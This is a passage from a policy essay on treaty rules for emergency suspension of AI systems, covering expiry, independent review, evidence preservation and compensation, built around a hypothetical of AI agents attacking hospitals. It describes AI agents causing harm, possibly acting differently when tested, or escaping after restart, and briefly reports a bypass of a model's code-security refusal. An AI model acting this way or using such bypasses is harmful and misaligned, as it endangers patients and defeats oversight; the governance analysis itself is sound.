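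Those commitments included working with the government on standards for future releases, which went well beyond repairing the bypass. Whoever controls an open-ended halt has this kind of bargaining power. A treaty should therefore limit the conditions for ending a suspension to those that address the danger that caused it. Otherwise, C could keep a company's account frozen until the company agreed to something unrelated.

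### Expiry and renewal

The simplest protection is automatic expiry. If the June order had carried the 72-hour limit suggested earlier for a duty panel, it would have expired on the evening of Monday 15 June unless somebody renewed it. The department would have had to answer Anthropic's evidence about other models within those three days, whereas under an order with no end date, the company had to persuade the department to act.

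Expiry also makes sense because the case for a halt usually weakens with time. Let k be the hourly cost of the halt, with p still the probability that the danger is real and h the harm per hour if the system runs. Another hour of suspension is worthwhile if ph > k, or p > k/h. Suppose halting a large data centre costs $10 million an hour, and a real attack would do $200 million of harm an hour on the first night. A 5 percent chance of danger is then enough to justify the halt. By the third day C has changed its hospitals' passwords and restored some records, so a restart could do only $20 million of harm an hour. The threshold rises to 50 percent, and the evidence that justified the halt on the first night is no longer enough.

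A treaty could reflect this by requiring a higher vote for each renewal. The first might need a majority of the votes cast, with at least half the council voting, and the second a two-thirds majority. With the earlier split of 20 in favour, 12 against and 19 abstaining, the first renewal would pass, but the second would need 22 of the 32 votes cast and would fail by two.

The drawback is that 11 governments could then release a system that was still dangerous. Some might do so to please A, or because their own companies use the same data centre. The council could reduce this risk by also voting on narrower measures, such as keeping the agents frozen while the rest of the data centre restarts. The lower voting threshold could apply for longer to a small freeze like this.

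C might also try to avoid expiry by refiling the same request as soon as the first order lapsed. The clause should require new evidence for a second order against the same system. A resumed attack would count as new evidence, so the operator would have to be ready to freeze the account again within minutes.

### The time limits in TRIPS

Article 50 of TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property, requires members to give their courts a power that resembles an emergency freeze. A judge can order someone to stop an apparent infringement, or to preserve evidence, before hearing that person's side if delay would probably cause irreparable harm or somebody might destroy the evidence. The people affected must receive notice without delay, at the latest once the measure has taken effect, and can then ask for a review at which they have a right to be heard.

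The applicant must also start a full case within a reasonable period, which the judge may set. If the judge sets none, the limit is 20 working days or 31 calendar days, whichever is longer. Twenty working days normally take four weeks, so the 31 days usually apply unless there are several public holidays.

This limit is weaker than automatic expiry because the defendant has to ask for the measure to end. It also governs only how soon the applicant must start a case, so once the case begins, the measure can continue until judgment. TRIPS has a stricter rule for suspected counterfeits held at customs. Officials must release the goods after ten working days unless they have heard that a case has begun or that another authority has prolonged the hold, provided the goods meet the other import conditions. In appropriate cases, they can extend the period by another ten working days.

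TRIPS concerns disputes between private parties in national courts, and a month is far too long for an AI emergency. But its sequence suits a suspension clause, because it allows a judge to act first and then requires the applicant to justify the measure. C could have 24 hours to file its full grounds. If it missed that deadline, the freeze would end without the operator having to request it.

### The sanctions Ombudsperson

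A United Nations sanctions list requires governments to freeze the assets of people and groups linked to Islamic State and Al-Qaida. The committee that keeps the list has the same 15 members as the Security Council. In 2009 the Council created the office of an independent Ombudsperson, who examines the case of anyone on the list who asks. The Ombudsperson gathers information for four months, spends another two discussing the case with the person, and can extend each stage by up to two months. The Ombudsperson then sends the committee a report with a recommendation.

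If the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the sanctions on that person end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all its members agree to keep them. But any member can have the question sent to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto, and the sanctions continue until the Council decides. Annex II of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2734 (2024)* sets out the current procedure. Even without a referral, a case that runs through every stage takes more than eight months.

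According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson, the committee granted 70 of the first 100 requests that went through the whole process. Those decisions took 65 individuals and 28 entities off the list. By 2024 the committee had never overturned one of the Ombudsperson's recommendations. Removal does not show that they were innocent when listed, because the Ombudsperson considers whether there is still a good reason to keep them on the list. But an independent reviewer appears able to change outcomes without making the final decision, if the measure ends unless governments agree to continue it.

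An AI clause could use this default with a much shorter deadline. If the reviewers found that an account was safe to restart, the freeze would end six hours later unless the council voted to keep it. One member's right to refer the matter elsewhere would suit the clause poorly, because C could use it to prolong every suspension.

### Advice on ending longer agreements

The same question arises for agreements that would limit AI development for years. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July workshop paper, Finke (2026) asks when signatories should relax a cap on the computing power used in training. Finke examined eight treaty regimes on weapons and the environment and found that none has specific criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their rules for ending obligations mainly cover a state that wants to leave early.

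Finke judges possible conditions by four standards. A condition should track the real level of risk, be easy to verify, leave states enough sovereignty, and have a good precedent. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it tracks risk poorly because the danger may outlast it. Progress in safety research and society's preparedness tracks the risk better but is harder to judge. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

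The four standards also apply to a short suspension, but their order of importance changes. Finke ranks accuracy first and verifiability third, which is reasonable when the parties have years to study the risk and an early end could be disastrous. When a suspension lasts only hours, verifiability matters more, because officials need a condition they can check that night. A crude time limit also does less damage, because the operator can freeze the account again if the attack resumes. That argument fails if the agents could escape permanently in the first minute after a restart, so any restart should begin without an internet connection.

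Finke's plan to write the conditions later would work here only on a much shorter schedule. The order could freeze the account first, and the reviewers could specify within a day what the company must repair. The five-year term and the four months' notice don't apply. Finke based the notice period on how quickly an outside state could build a large data centre, which is irrelevant to a frozen account.

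Two of Finke's smaller points are more useful. First, the absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety, and somebody who wants restrictions to continue could cause an incident on purpose. If the attacks on C's hospitals stop when the operator freezes the account, this suggests that C identified the right account, but it is little evidence that a restart would be safe. The second point comes from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, under which a state that withdraws during an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. A suspension clause could similarly keep B bound by any suspension already running when it gives notice of withdrawal, so B could not withdraw to rescue one company.

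### Saving the evidence and restarting

A suspension is reversible only if the operator saves what it needs for a restart. Perez found that none of the forty instruments he surveyed fully specifies what an operator must preserve. For the hospital case, the list would include the model's weights if they are in the data centre, the agents' programs and stored memory, the access logs, and any messages between agents. Without handing over the files, the operator could send the reviewers a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

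The operator should also turn off automatic deletion. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Under a similar policy, the records of the first night would be deleted a day before the 31-day limit in TRIPS expired.

Restarting agents from saved files can also restart the attack if their memory contains stolen passwords and a half-finished plan. The company should keep that memory as evidence and restart the agents without it, although this may lose some legitimate work.

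The June return offers a partial model for a staged restart. Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, came back first because only vetted organisations could use it. Fable needed a new classifier before it reopened to the public. Perez regards this as a structured, evidence-based reopening, which existing laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect. But the classifier's success in blocking one technique in over 99 percent of cases shows only that Anthropic repaired the reported bypass. A restart test for autonomous agents would also have to check whether they looked for another way around the block.

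Some users cannot safely wait for these stages. Chavez argues that when the United States cuts off an ally, AI systems that support essential services such as health care should keep running. The United States has softened other cut-offs. When it banned the Russian security firm Kaspersky, it let the firm's American customers receive updates for a time. The June order had no such exemption at first. It took the models away from network defenders as well as the public, and the list of approved organisations came two weeks later. Thezvi relays reports that the United States refused Britain's request for an exemption.

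Exemptions work only if the supplier can identify exempt users. *The Off Switch* (Appleton, 2026) points out that AI models do not check who is using them. Hospitals would need separate access keys before an emergency, and drills should test whether those keys still work when all other access is suspended.

Attackers will also look for the exempt keys, and the agents in the example are already inside hospital networks. An exemption should therefore cover only named functions, such as reading patient records, and exclude access to outside systems. If the evidence shows that the agents are using a hospital's key, the operator should replace it immediately and confirm the new one by telephone. Whatever the treaty provides, a hospital that cannot run safely for even ten minutes without the AI system needs a backup.

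### Who should review the order

Courts are the most independent reviewers but usually the slowest. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the June order on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses questions that suit a court. The order cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but applied to foreign nationals from every country, and it was unclear whether sending a prompt to a model on an American server makes the answer an export. Judges can settle such questions properly over months, but C and the operator need to know within a day or two whether the logs support the freeze.

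The body that issued the order can review it fastest because it already has the evidence, but it has a reason to defend its own decision. In June the Commerce Department issued the order, tested the repair and decided when to lift the controls. A different office in the department did the testing, but Lutnick was in charge of both offices. No other department had to agree. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

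A small expert panel is the best choice for the first review, provided that none of its members took part in the original decision or comes from A, B or C. It could check the facts in a day and leave questions of law and money to a court. Its members would need secure jobs, because reviewers who depend on the governments whose decisions they review for renewal may hesitate to embarrass them. The Ombudsperson's mandate, for example, lasts only until June 2027 unless the Security Council extends it, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2024).

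A request for review should not pause the suspension order, because every operator would then request one immediately and the agents would be back online before anyone had read the logs. Neither TRIPS nor the sanctions procedure automatically pauses a measure under review, and the American kill switch bill would also keep an order in force during an appeal. Keeping the order in force is fair only if the review is quick, so the clause should end the suspension if the reviewers miss their deadline, unless the operator caused the delay by withholding records. The reviewers should also be able to release part of a system as soon as they know it is harmless.

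A court that finds a procedural fault can leave a suspension in force long enough for the fault to be corrected. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because the EU had not told him the evidence against him. It kept the freeze in place for up to three months to give the EU time to correct this. A few hours would usually be enough to correct a similar fault in an AI suspension.

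### Reviewing secret evidence

Reviewers cannot do much if the evidence is also secret from them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested in June that the Commerce Department could end speculation about its motives by stating publicly what the threat was, what steps were needed to remove it, and whether other models had similar weaknesses. A suspension order could include a similar summary for the operator, even if the technical details stayed confidential.

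Security-cleared reviewers could then examine the details. The members of Congress offered to hold a classified meeting for the same purpose. The Ombudsperson has a weaker arrangement, since governments can choose whether to share confidential material with the office. In an AI treaty, the rule suggested for triggers should also apply to reviews, so that evidence C withholds from the reviewers carries no weight.

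The operator also needs somebody to challenge evidence it cannot see. In some national security cases, British courts use special advocates, who are cleared lawyers who see the secret material and argue for the person affected, but generally cannot discuss it with that person afterwards. This can be a serious handicap, because the advocate may miss an innocent explanation that the client would spot at once. In the hospital case, the advocate should at least be able to ask the company what its account was doing at certain times, without revealing how C learned of the activity.

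In June, Anthropic showed Amazon's report to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. As thezvi quotes her, the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review it for security problems but agreed to "fix this code", and the researchers then turned the results into test scripts through several manual steps. She told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the report. Her view does not settle the dispute, because Anthropic chose her and the government may have had other evidence. But she tested the public claims within days, and a treaty panel with access to both sides' material could do the same.

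A government may still claim that national security puts its decision beyond review. Appleton notes that in 2019 a WTO panel rejected an absolute version of this claim in a dispute over Russian restrictions on goods in transit. The panel held that a state must invoke the security exception in good faith and explain its security interest plausibly. Many weak reasons would meet this standard. The treaty should allow a suspension to last more than a few days only if the reviewers find that the danger is probably real.

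### A timetable for the hospital case

Suppose the operator freezes the account at 2:10 a.m. on a Monday. The company in A insists the attack was an accident and wants its agents back. The deadlines below are illustrative.

| Time | What happens | What is running |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, Monday | The operator saves the files and logs by 3 a.m. and moves a clinic's record system to a separate account. C files its full grounds that evening. | The clinic's records only |
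| Day 2, Tuesday | The reviewers hear the company and the special advocate. They find that the agents carried out the attack but that the account's billing programs are harmless. | Billing restarts |
| Day 3, Wednesday | C finishes changing its passwords. The council renews the freeze on the agents for seven days, by 20 votes to 12. | No change |
| Day 4, Thursday | The first order expires at 2:10 a.m. and the renewal begins. | No change |
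| Day 5, Friday | The company tests repaired agents, without their old memory, on computers with no internet connection. | Agents in isolation |
| Day 8, Monday | The reviewers approve a limited restart. | Agents that can reach only approved addresses |
| Day 10, Wednesday | C asks for another renewal. The vote is again 20 to 12, short of two thirds. | No change |
| Day 11, Thursday | The suspension ends at 2:10 a.m. | Everything |

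The company then has until day 31 to start a court case over whether the suspension was lawful, and the operator keeps the evidence until that case ends. If the reviewers had found on Tuesday that C had named the wrong account, the whole account would have restarted that day. If they had found that the company had ordered the attack, B's police could have kept the account closed under B's criminal law after the treaty suspension expired.

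## Who pays for a wrongful suspension

If the reviewers find on Tuesday that C named the wrong account, the company in A gets its agents back but has still lost more than a day's business. Unless the treaty requires someone else to pay, the company bears that loss.

C may have had good evidence that turned out to be misleading. Attackers might have broken into an innocent customer's account and used it as a relay, as OpenAI's agents did with a Modal customer in July. Or C may have been careless, for instance by misreading the time zone in its own logs, or dishonest, for instance by deliberately naming a competitor of one of its own companies. Or C may have been right about the agents but had the whole data centre shut down when freezing one account would have worked. In that case, only the excess is wrongful. With the illustrative costs used earlier, halting the data centre costs $200 million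 and freezing the account costs $1 million, so the claim is for $199 million.

AI proposals offer little help with any of these cases. Article XII contains no rule on compensation for a mistaken strike, either in the draft by Scher and colleagues or in the earlier version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The British amendment would have let the High Court order compensation, but only for measures Britain had taken. The more developed rules concern ships, weapons inspections and trade, and apply to AI only by analogy.

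### Ships stopped by mistake

Under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a foreign ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect piracy or certain other offences. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the boarded ship did nothing to justify it, that ship must receive compensation for any loss or damage, even if the warship's captain acted reasonably.

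Article 106 covers the seizure of a suspected pirate ship, a more serious step than boarding one. The seizing state is liable only if it lacked "adequate grounds". A state that makes a reasonable mistake can therefore owe compensation for boarding a ship but not, under this article, for seizing one. This difference makes some sense because a seizure requires stronger evidence.

The 2005 maritime protocol covers all three kinds of wrongful suspension. In the text published by the Centre for International Law, states must pay for harm from their measures if the grounds prove unfounded, again provided that the ship did nothing to justify the measures. They must also pay if the measures were unlawful or went beyond what was reasonably required given the available information. The protocol also gives flag states two protections that B would want. A flag state does not become liable just by authorising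 a boarding, and it may attach conditions about responsibility to its permission.

The condition that the ship did nothing to justify the measure would also suit AI. Suppose the company's agents had scanned C's hospital networks without breaking in, or the company had refused to show anyone its logs. C's suspicion would be wrong, but the company would have helped cause it and should recover less compensation, or none.

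### The *Heroic Idun* award

A recent judgment shows what a wrongful detention can cost. On 10 August 2022, Nigeria asked Equatorial Guinea, by WhatsApp and diplomatic note, to arrest the *Heroic Idun*, a Marshall Islands-flagged tanker. Nigeria suspected the ship of trying to load crude oil without approval. Two days later, Equatorial Guinea's navy stopped it off São Tomé and Príncipe. Equatorial Guinea held the ship for 92 days, fined its master, and then handed the ship and crew to Nigeria, which kept them until May 2023.

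The Marshall Islands took the case to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), where Equatorial Guinea argued that it had been fighting piracy. *Special Chamber Delivers Its Judgment* (ITLOS, 2026) reports that the judges found no adequate grounds for suspecting piracy. Nigeria's messages did not describe an attack on another ship, and Equatorial Guinea had made no inquiries in the roughly 60 hours between the request and the arrest.

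The chamber awarded about $12.1 million, plus €2 million to repay the fine, with interest on most of the total. The largest items were $5.9 million for lost hire of the ship and almost $4.2 million for the crew's suffering. Maritime Review's *Landmark judgement against African State* (2026) calls this the largest sum ITLOS has ever awarded. Guinea had to pay $2,123,357 plus interest in an earlier case over the arrest of the *Saiga*, according to ITLOS's *Tribunal Awards US $2,123,357 as Compensation for Arrest and Detention of Vessel* (1999).

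In the *Heroic Idun* case, the chamber held that the piracy rules did not apply. It based the award on breaches of the ship's freedom of navigation and of the Marshall Islands' authority over the ship, not on Article 110. The case is therefore evidence of how judges count losses, but not of how they would treat a reasonable mistake.

Equatorial Guinea also had to pay for acting on another state's request. It argued that it had detained the ship only because Nigeria asked it to. In the full judgment, ITLOS's *The M/T “Heroic Idun” (No. 2) Case* (2026), the chamber replied with a passage from a UN commentary on state responsibility, which denies states any defence of "superior orders". Nigeria was not a party to the case and paid nothing.

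If B halts a system at C's request, A may bring a claim against B while C stays out of court. B would be in a stronger position than Equatorial Guinea if A had also joined the treaty, because A would then have agreed to the procedure. But the chamber held that a regional code on maritime crime could not give its signatories extra powers over other states' ships. Likewise, a treaty between B and C could not cancel A's rights under a separate agreement with B, such as one protecting foreign investors. The clause should therefore require C to reimburse B for anything B has to pay because it followed C's request, unless B made the mistake itself.

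### Abusive inspections and security deposits

The Chemical Weapons Convention considers charging a state for a challenge inspection only if that state abused its right to request one. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* obliges members to refrain from unfounded requests. After each inspection, the Executive Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right. If it did, the Council "shall examine" whether that state should bear any of the financial implications. The Council may decide against charging it, and the article does not provide any compensation for the inspected state. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the Council has never had to make this decision.

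The test-ban treaty has more specific penalties. If its council rejects an inspection request as frivolous or abusive, it may charge the requesting state for the preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and to sit on the council. Losing the right to make requests could deter a rich state that would hardly notice a fine, but a complete ban would be dangerous in an AI treaty because the state might later face a real attack. A state that had abused the clause could instead have to wait for examiners to check its evidence before systems were halted at its request.

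TRIPS has more detailed rules on money. Under the text reproduced in the Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS Agreement*, a judge may require the applicant for an emergency order to deposit enough security to protect the defendant and prevent abuse. The judge may order the applicant to compensate the defendant if the order is later revoked, if it lapses because of something the applicant did or failed to do, or if it turns out there was no infringement. A separate article covers applicants who abuse the procedures. South Centre's *TRIPS Flexibilities relating to Enforcement* (2021) gives the example of sham litigation meant to distort competition, which resembles a state falsely claiming an AI emergency to harm a commercial rival.

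TRIPS requires governments to give judges these powers but does not specify when judges should use them. *Preliminary Injunctions* (2025), a set of guidelines for a comparative legal study, notes that courts differ on the nature and extent of the applicant's liability. Finland makes applicants pay even if they were not at fault, and the EU's Court of Justice accepted that rule in 2024.

Drafters of rules for private arbitration also considered a strict approach. In October 2002 a working group of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission, agreed that a party seeking an interim measure should have to provide security and be strictly liable. The text UNCITRAL adopted in 2006 was less strict. It let arbitrators decide whether to require security for most measures, and it made the party liable only if the arbitrators later decided that, in the circumstances, they should not have granted the measure.

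| Rule | Reasonable alarm that proves false | Careless or abusive request | Measure too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the sea, boarding | Compensation | Compensation | No specific rule |
| Law of the sea, seizure | None if the grounds were adequate | Compensation | No specific rule |
| Maritime protocol | Compensation | Compensation | Compensation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | None | Council considers charging the requesting state | None |
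| TRIPS | A judge may award it | A judge may award it | No specific rule |

A deposit would be useful in an AI treaty because winning a judgment against a state is easier than collecting the money. C cannot arrange one at two in the morning, so each member would have to pay it on joining. TRIPS also provides that security for holding goods at customs must not unreasonably deter people from using the procedure. By that standard, a deposit that covers the losses from an account freeze would be acceptable for almost any government, but one that covers the losses from a data centre shutdown would be too large.

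In some customs disputes, TRIPS also lets the owner of the goods deposit money to have them released. This would work badly for AI, because a deposit that can protect a patent holder from financial loss cannot protect C's patients from agents that have just restarted.

### Who may claim, and for which losses

A suspension can harm many people besides the company whose account the operator froze. The data centre loses fees, its other customers lose service, and a product may stop working for users in other countries. Under TRIPS, the importer, the consignee and the owner of wrongly detained goods may all receive compensation. In the *Heroic Idun* case, the Marshall Islands claimed for the ship as a unit, including everyone involved or interested in its operation, so the owners and the crew did not have to bring separate cases.

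An AI treaty could work similarly. B would present one claim for the operator and everyone else who lost service at the site, and A would present the company's claim. Users in third countries would claim through the supplier they had paid. Grouping the claims would make it easier to spot two claims for the same money, such as a cloud company's claim for its full fee and a customer's claim for a refund of that fee.

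The *Heroic Idun* award is also a useful guide to which losses should count. It covered fuel, extra wages, port fees, repairs and lost hire. For a data centre, the equivalents would be computing time customers had paid for but could not use, staff overtime, restart costs, and revenue lost during the halt. A fall in the company's share price or a missed chance to beat a competitor is much harder to trace to the halt, and compensating for it could make one mistaken freeze ruinously expensive for C. Patients who suffered because a clinic lost its records should have a claim that takes priority over any commercial one.

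The clause should also set an end date for the losses it covers. The chamber refused compensation for the months the *Heroic Idun* spent in Nigeria because the Marshall Islands had not shown a sufficiently direct link to Equatorial Guinea's actions. If B's police keep an account closed for their own reasons after the suspension has ended, C should not have to pay for the extra time.

A treaty could publish fixed rates for small losses, such as an hourly rate for idle servers, and so avoid years of argument over invoices. In the *Heroic Idun* case, the chamber awarded $1,750 a day for each of the 26 crew members, which comes to $4,186,000 over 92 days. That judgment came almost four years after the arrest.

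### Five ways to divide the cost

Under strict liability, C pays whenever the alarm proves false, however good its evidence was. The argument is that C gets the protection, while the innocent company did not choose the risk. The rule is also simple to apply, since the reviewers only have to decide whether the account took part in the attack, not what C knew or believed.

Under fault-based liability, C would pay only if it had been careless or dishonest. This suits emergencies, because a low trigger produces mostly false alarms even if everyone behaves perfectly, and it seems unfair to penalise C for following the agreed rule. But if C was not at fault, the innocent company bears the whole cost, and reviewers may need to see secret intelligence to decide whether C was careful.

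All members benefit from the power to halt dangerous systems, so they could instead share the cost of wrongful suspensions through a fund. The international oil pollution funds are a precedent, although they pay for spills, not mistaken enforcement. The shipowner's insurer usually pays first, up to a limit, and the main fund covers further losses up to a higher limit. The money comes from companies and other bodies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. An AI fund could charge cloud companies according to their computing capacity.

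A capped payment is easier for parliaments to approve and for insurers to price. A cap makes sense if the largest possible loss is so high that no government would accept unlimited liability. The company bears any loss above the cap, so the cap should be higher for the broadest measures and should not apply to injured patients.

Immunity for suspensions made in good faith removes the fear of having to pay damages. An official who has ten minutes to decide should think about the hospitals, and a company that loses an hour of service can usually absorb the loss. TRIPS allows governments to exempt public authorities and officials only for actions taken or intended in good faith. The telecommunication union's constitution goes further, disclaiming responsibility towards users without requiring good faith. The case for immunity is good for individual officials and for very short suspensions, but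 it gets weaker as a suspension becomes longer and more expensive.

### How payment changes the decision to ask

The choice of rule affects how often states ask for a suspension. Let c again be the cost of the suspension, eL the loss it would avert if the danger is real, and p the probability that it is real. C pays a share s of the cost, but only if the alarm is false. Asking is then worthwhile for C when p × eL > (1 − p) × sc, or

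p > sc/(sc + eL).

If C pays the full cost of halting a $200 million data centre and has $5 billion to lose, the threshold is 0.2/5.2, or about 4 percent. This is close to the threshold at which the halt benefits the countries as a group, so full liability makes C take proper account of the losses in A and B.

For a small state with only $0.3 billion at stake, the threshold is 0.2/0.5, or 40 percent. If nobody else is in danger, the state should hesitate before halting a data centre, because the halt costs two thirds as much as the harm it could prevent. But if the same agents threaten another $4.7 billion of damage elsewhere, a halt is worthwhile for everyone together once the chance of harm reaches about 4 percent. The small state still won't ask for one until the chance reaches 40 percent, because it would be protecting its neighbours at its own risk.

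Full liability may also deter poorer states from making justified requests when they are the only victims. A hospital in a poor country may treat as many patients as one in a rich country, but its closure will count as a smaller financial loss. And a government that could not easily pay $200 million may decline to request a suspension even when the expected benefit exceeds the expected liability.

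A fund can correct this if the requesting state pays only part of the cost. The next table shows how likely the danger would have to be before each state requested a halt costing $200 million.

| Share of the cost the requesting state pays | Large state, $5 billion at stake | Small state, $0.3 billion at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 3.8 percent | 40 percent |
| 25 percent | 1 percent | 14 percent |
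| 6 percent | 0.2 percent | 3.8 percent |
| Nothing | Any suspicion | Any suspicion |

The 6 percent is the small state's $0.3 billion stake divided by the $5 billion at stake across all the countries. If the small state pays that share of the cost of a wrongful suspension, it requests suspensions at the threshold that is best for the whole group. A large state that paid only 6 percent would request them far too often, so the share has to rise with the state's own stake. Because states would argue about stakes during an emergency, the treaty could set each member's share in advance according to its national income.

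At a trigger of 4 percent, the fund would pay for 24 false alarms for every real danger, which could cost up to $4.8 billion at $200 million each. If B's investigators found each mistake quickly and most systems restarted without damage, the bill might be closer to $480 million. Twenty-four mistaken account freezes at $1 million each would cost $24 million at most. The small state can afford full liability for those freezes, because its threshold for asking would be only about 0.3 percent. The fund is needed mainly for the broader measures, which should be rare because they require stronger evidence and someone else's approval.

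A mixed rule is probably best. C would pay in full for a careless or abusive request. After a reasonable mistake, C would pay its fixed share and the fund would pay the rest, up to a cap. If a measure was too broad, the party that chose its scope would pay for the excess. That could be C, B, or an operator that closed the building after receiving an order to freeze one account. If an international panel chose the measure in good faith, the fund would pay.

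Charging C for mistaken requests also gives it a reason to act without asking. In April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites a week after the Douma attack. Greengarden argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. Cost probably wasn't why the coalition didn't ask, but a state facing a large bill might well prefer to sabotage a data centre secretly. The treaty should therefore make unauthorised interference more expensive than an honest but mistaken request.

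### Paying for a refusal

B can also cause harm by refusing a justified request. The *Corfu Channel* case is a precedent for making a state pay for failing to act. The court ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947 for failing to warn British ships about mines in Albanian waters, and Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

Suppose B had to pay 10 percent of the loss that a suspension would have averted, or $500 million in the example. If B also had to bear the $200 million cost of every halt, it would agree only if the chance of a real attack was above 40 percent. If C and the fund reimbursed B for false alarms, B would bear the cost only when the attack was real. B would then always do better to halt the system, however weak the evidence, because $200 million is less than $500 million. Compensation for false alarms therefore also makes hosts more willing to co-operate.

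But this arrangement would give B no reason to check C's evidence. B should be liable only if its refusal was unreasonable given what it knew at the time. It would owe nothing if it looked at the logs, found a specific mistake and explained it, even if B later turned out to be wrong, but it would have to pay if it gave an empty excuse or none at all.

C would also have to limit its own losses. Suppose B unreasonably refuses at 4:30 a.m., and the attack does $20 million of harm an hour until it ends at 10:30, for a total of $120 million. If C could have halved the harm by disconnecting some hospitals at 6:30, B should owe only $80 million: $40 million for the first two hours and $40 million for the next four. B would not owe anything for harm done before its deadline for answering.

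### Proving a harm that did not happen

A successful suspension prevents the disaster that would have proved it was needed. If the operator freezes the agents before they reach the hospitals, the company can say that the agents would never have attacked, and C may have no way to prove otherwise. A boarding party on a suspect ship has an easier job because it can open the containers and look for weapons.

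The treaty can avoid much of this problem by having reviewers judge events instead of predictions. If the trigger was a break-in, the reviewers need only establish whether the account took part in it, which they can often do from the logs. C would not have to prove how many patients might have died. If the trigger was an imminent danger with no break-in yet, the reviewers could ask whether a reasonable official would have acted on the same evidence.

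They could also rerun the saved agents on isolated computers. An attack in that test would support C, though the company might object that the test had provoked it. Harmless behaviour would prove less, because the agents might detect signs of a test or act differently on a second run.

An AI treaty could divide the burden of proof as ITLOS did. The tribunal noted that a party relying on an exception generally has to prove that the exception applies, and that a party seeking compensation generally has to prove that the wrongful act caused its loss. C would therefore have to show that it had grounds for the suspension, and the company would have to show what the halt had cost it. Deleting logs could count against the company, just as refusing to open them would.

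Some cases will remain uncertain, and mistakes by the reviewers would also discourage requests. If they wrongly classified half of all real dangers as false alarms, the small state that pays in full for false alarms would request a data centre halt only when the danger was at least 50 percent likely, instead of 40 percent. The reviewers should therefore be able to find that a danger was neither proved nor disproved. The fund would then pay the company at a fixed rate, perhaps half its direct losses, and the requesting state would pay nothing. That state would have to show the reviewers all the evidence it had relied on. Otherwise, a state with a weak case could avoid paying by withholding evidence.

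## Why states might accept or refuse

Compensation can repay a company for lost computing time, but a government deciding whether to accept a suspension clause must also consider losses that no fund can cover. The case for accepting depends largely on whether the state mainly builds AI systems, hosts them or relies on those of others.

### What a state gives up

A member loses some control over the companies on its territory. Today B can promise a cloud company that only B's own regulators and courts can order it to stop a customer's work. After joining, B could no longer promise this because a foreign government could initiate a halt, and customers with a choice of countries might go elsewhere.

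Checking a suspension request can expose secrets. A data centre's logs may show who its customers are, whether they include the army, and how large their models are. Examiners with a duty of confidentiality reduce this risk, but a state that gets an account frozen could still learn something by watching which services in another country stop working.

The economic damage can also outlast a halt. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) describes the collapse of Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank with a Russian parent. After the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the parent in 2022, other banks blocked the subsidiary's accounts and many of its digital suppliers said they could no longer support it. It went bankrupt although it was still solvent. Some of a data centre's customers might be just as fragile, although sanctions differ from emergency halts and banks depend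 on confidence more than most businesses do.

A rival could also time its request to do the most harm. It might ask for a halt just before a product launch, or ask to suspend the account that runs B's network defences shortly before attacking those networks. Examiners and caps on requests would make this harder, but B's security officials would still have to plan for it.

### What it gets in return

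Every member gains the same right against the others, so B could have a system in C halted if B's own hospitals came under attack. Members also gain a lawful alternative to sabotage. This benefits B too, because a state that hosts a dangerous system and has no procedure for stopping it is a more likely target for sabotage or a military strike.

Under a treaty clause, companies would know in advance who could halt their systems, on what evidence and for how long. The June order against Anthropic offered none of this certainty. If the clause included an expiry date and compensation, a company might reasonably prefer it to the export powers governments already have.

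Arithmetic shows why the bargain appeals to some states more than others. Suppose each state makes two requests a year to freeze an account, one request in five is justified, and each justified freeze saves the requesting state $100 million. Its requests then save it an average of 2 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $40 million, a year. Each freeze on a state's own territory costs it $1 million. The last column assumes that requesting states fully reimburse the cost of false alarms.

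| Freezes on the state's territory each year | Yearly balance without compensation | Yearly balance with compensation |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$40 million | +$38.4 million |
| 20 | +$20 million | +$34.4 million |
| 100 | −$60 million | +$18.4 million |

Without compensation, a state loses by joining if it receives more than 40 requests a year. With compensation, it loses only if it receives more than 192. Paying for mistakes therefore costs a state with no data centres very little and could persuade a large host to join. The calculation leaves out secrets, bargaining power and national pride, which may matter more to a large host than the money.

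### Who has most to gain

States agree to a reciprocal rule most easily when none of them knows which side of it they will be on, but in AI they mostly do know. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, that the main players' interests are too far apart for binding co-ordination under present conditions.

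The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies, but Wilkinson and colleagues see no incentive for it to constrain them by treaty, because it can regulate them at home. It would probably receive many more suspension requests than it made. It also has less need for other states' consent, because it has strong cyber forces and legal power over the American suppliers that much of the world uses. It has most to gain from a clause when dangerous agents use a foreign model and run on foreign computers, especially in a country where it would not risk a secret operation.

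According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. A narrow clause would not require that access, because examiners only need an account's connection records for a few hours to freeze it. China might still object to foreign examiners on principle, but it also has a reason to accept the clause, since American AI agents could attack its hospitals and power grids.

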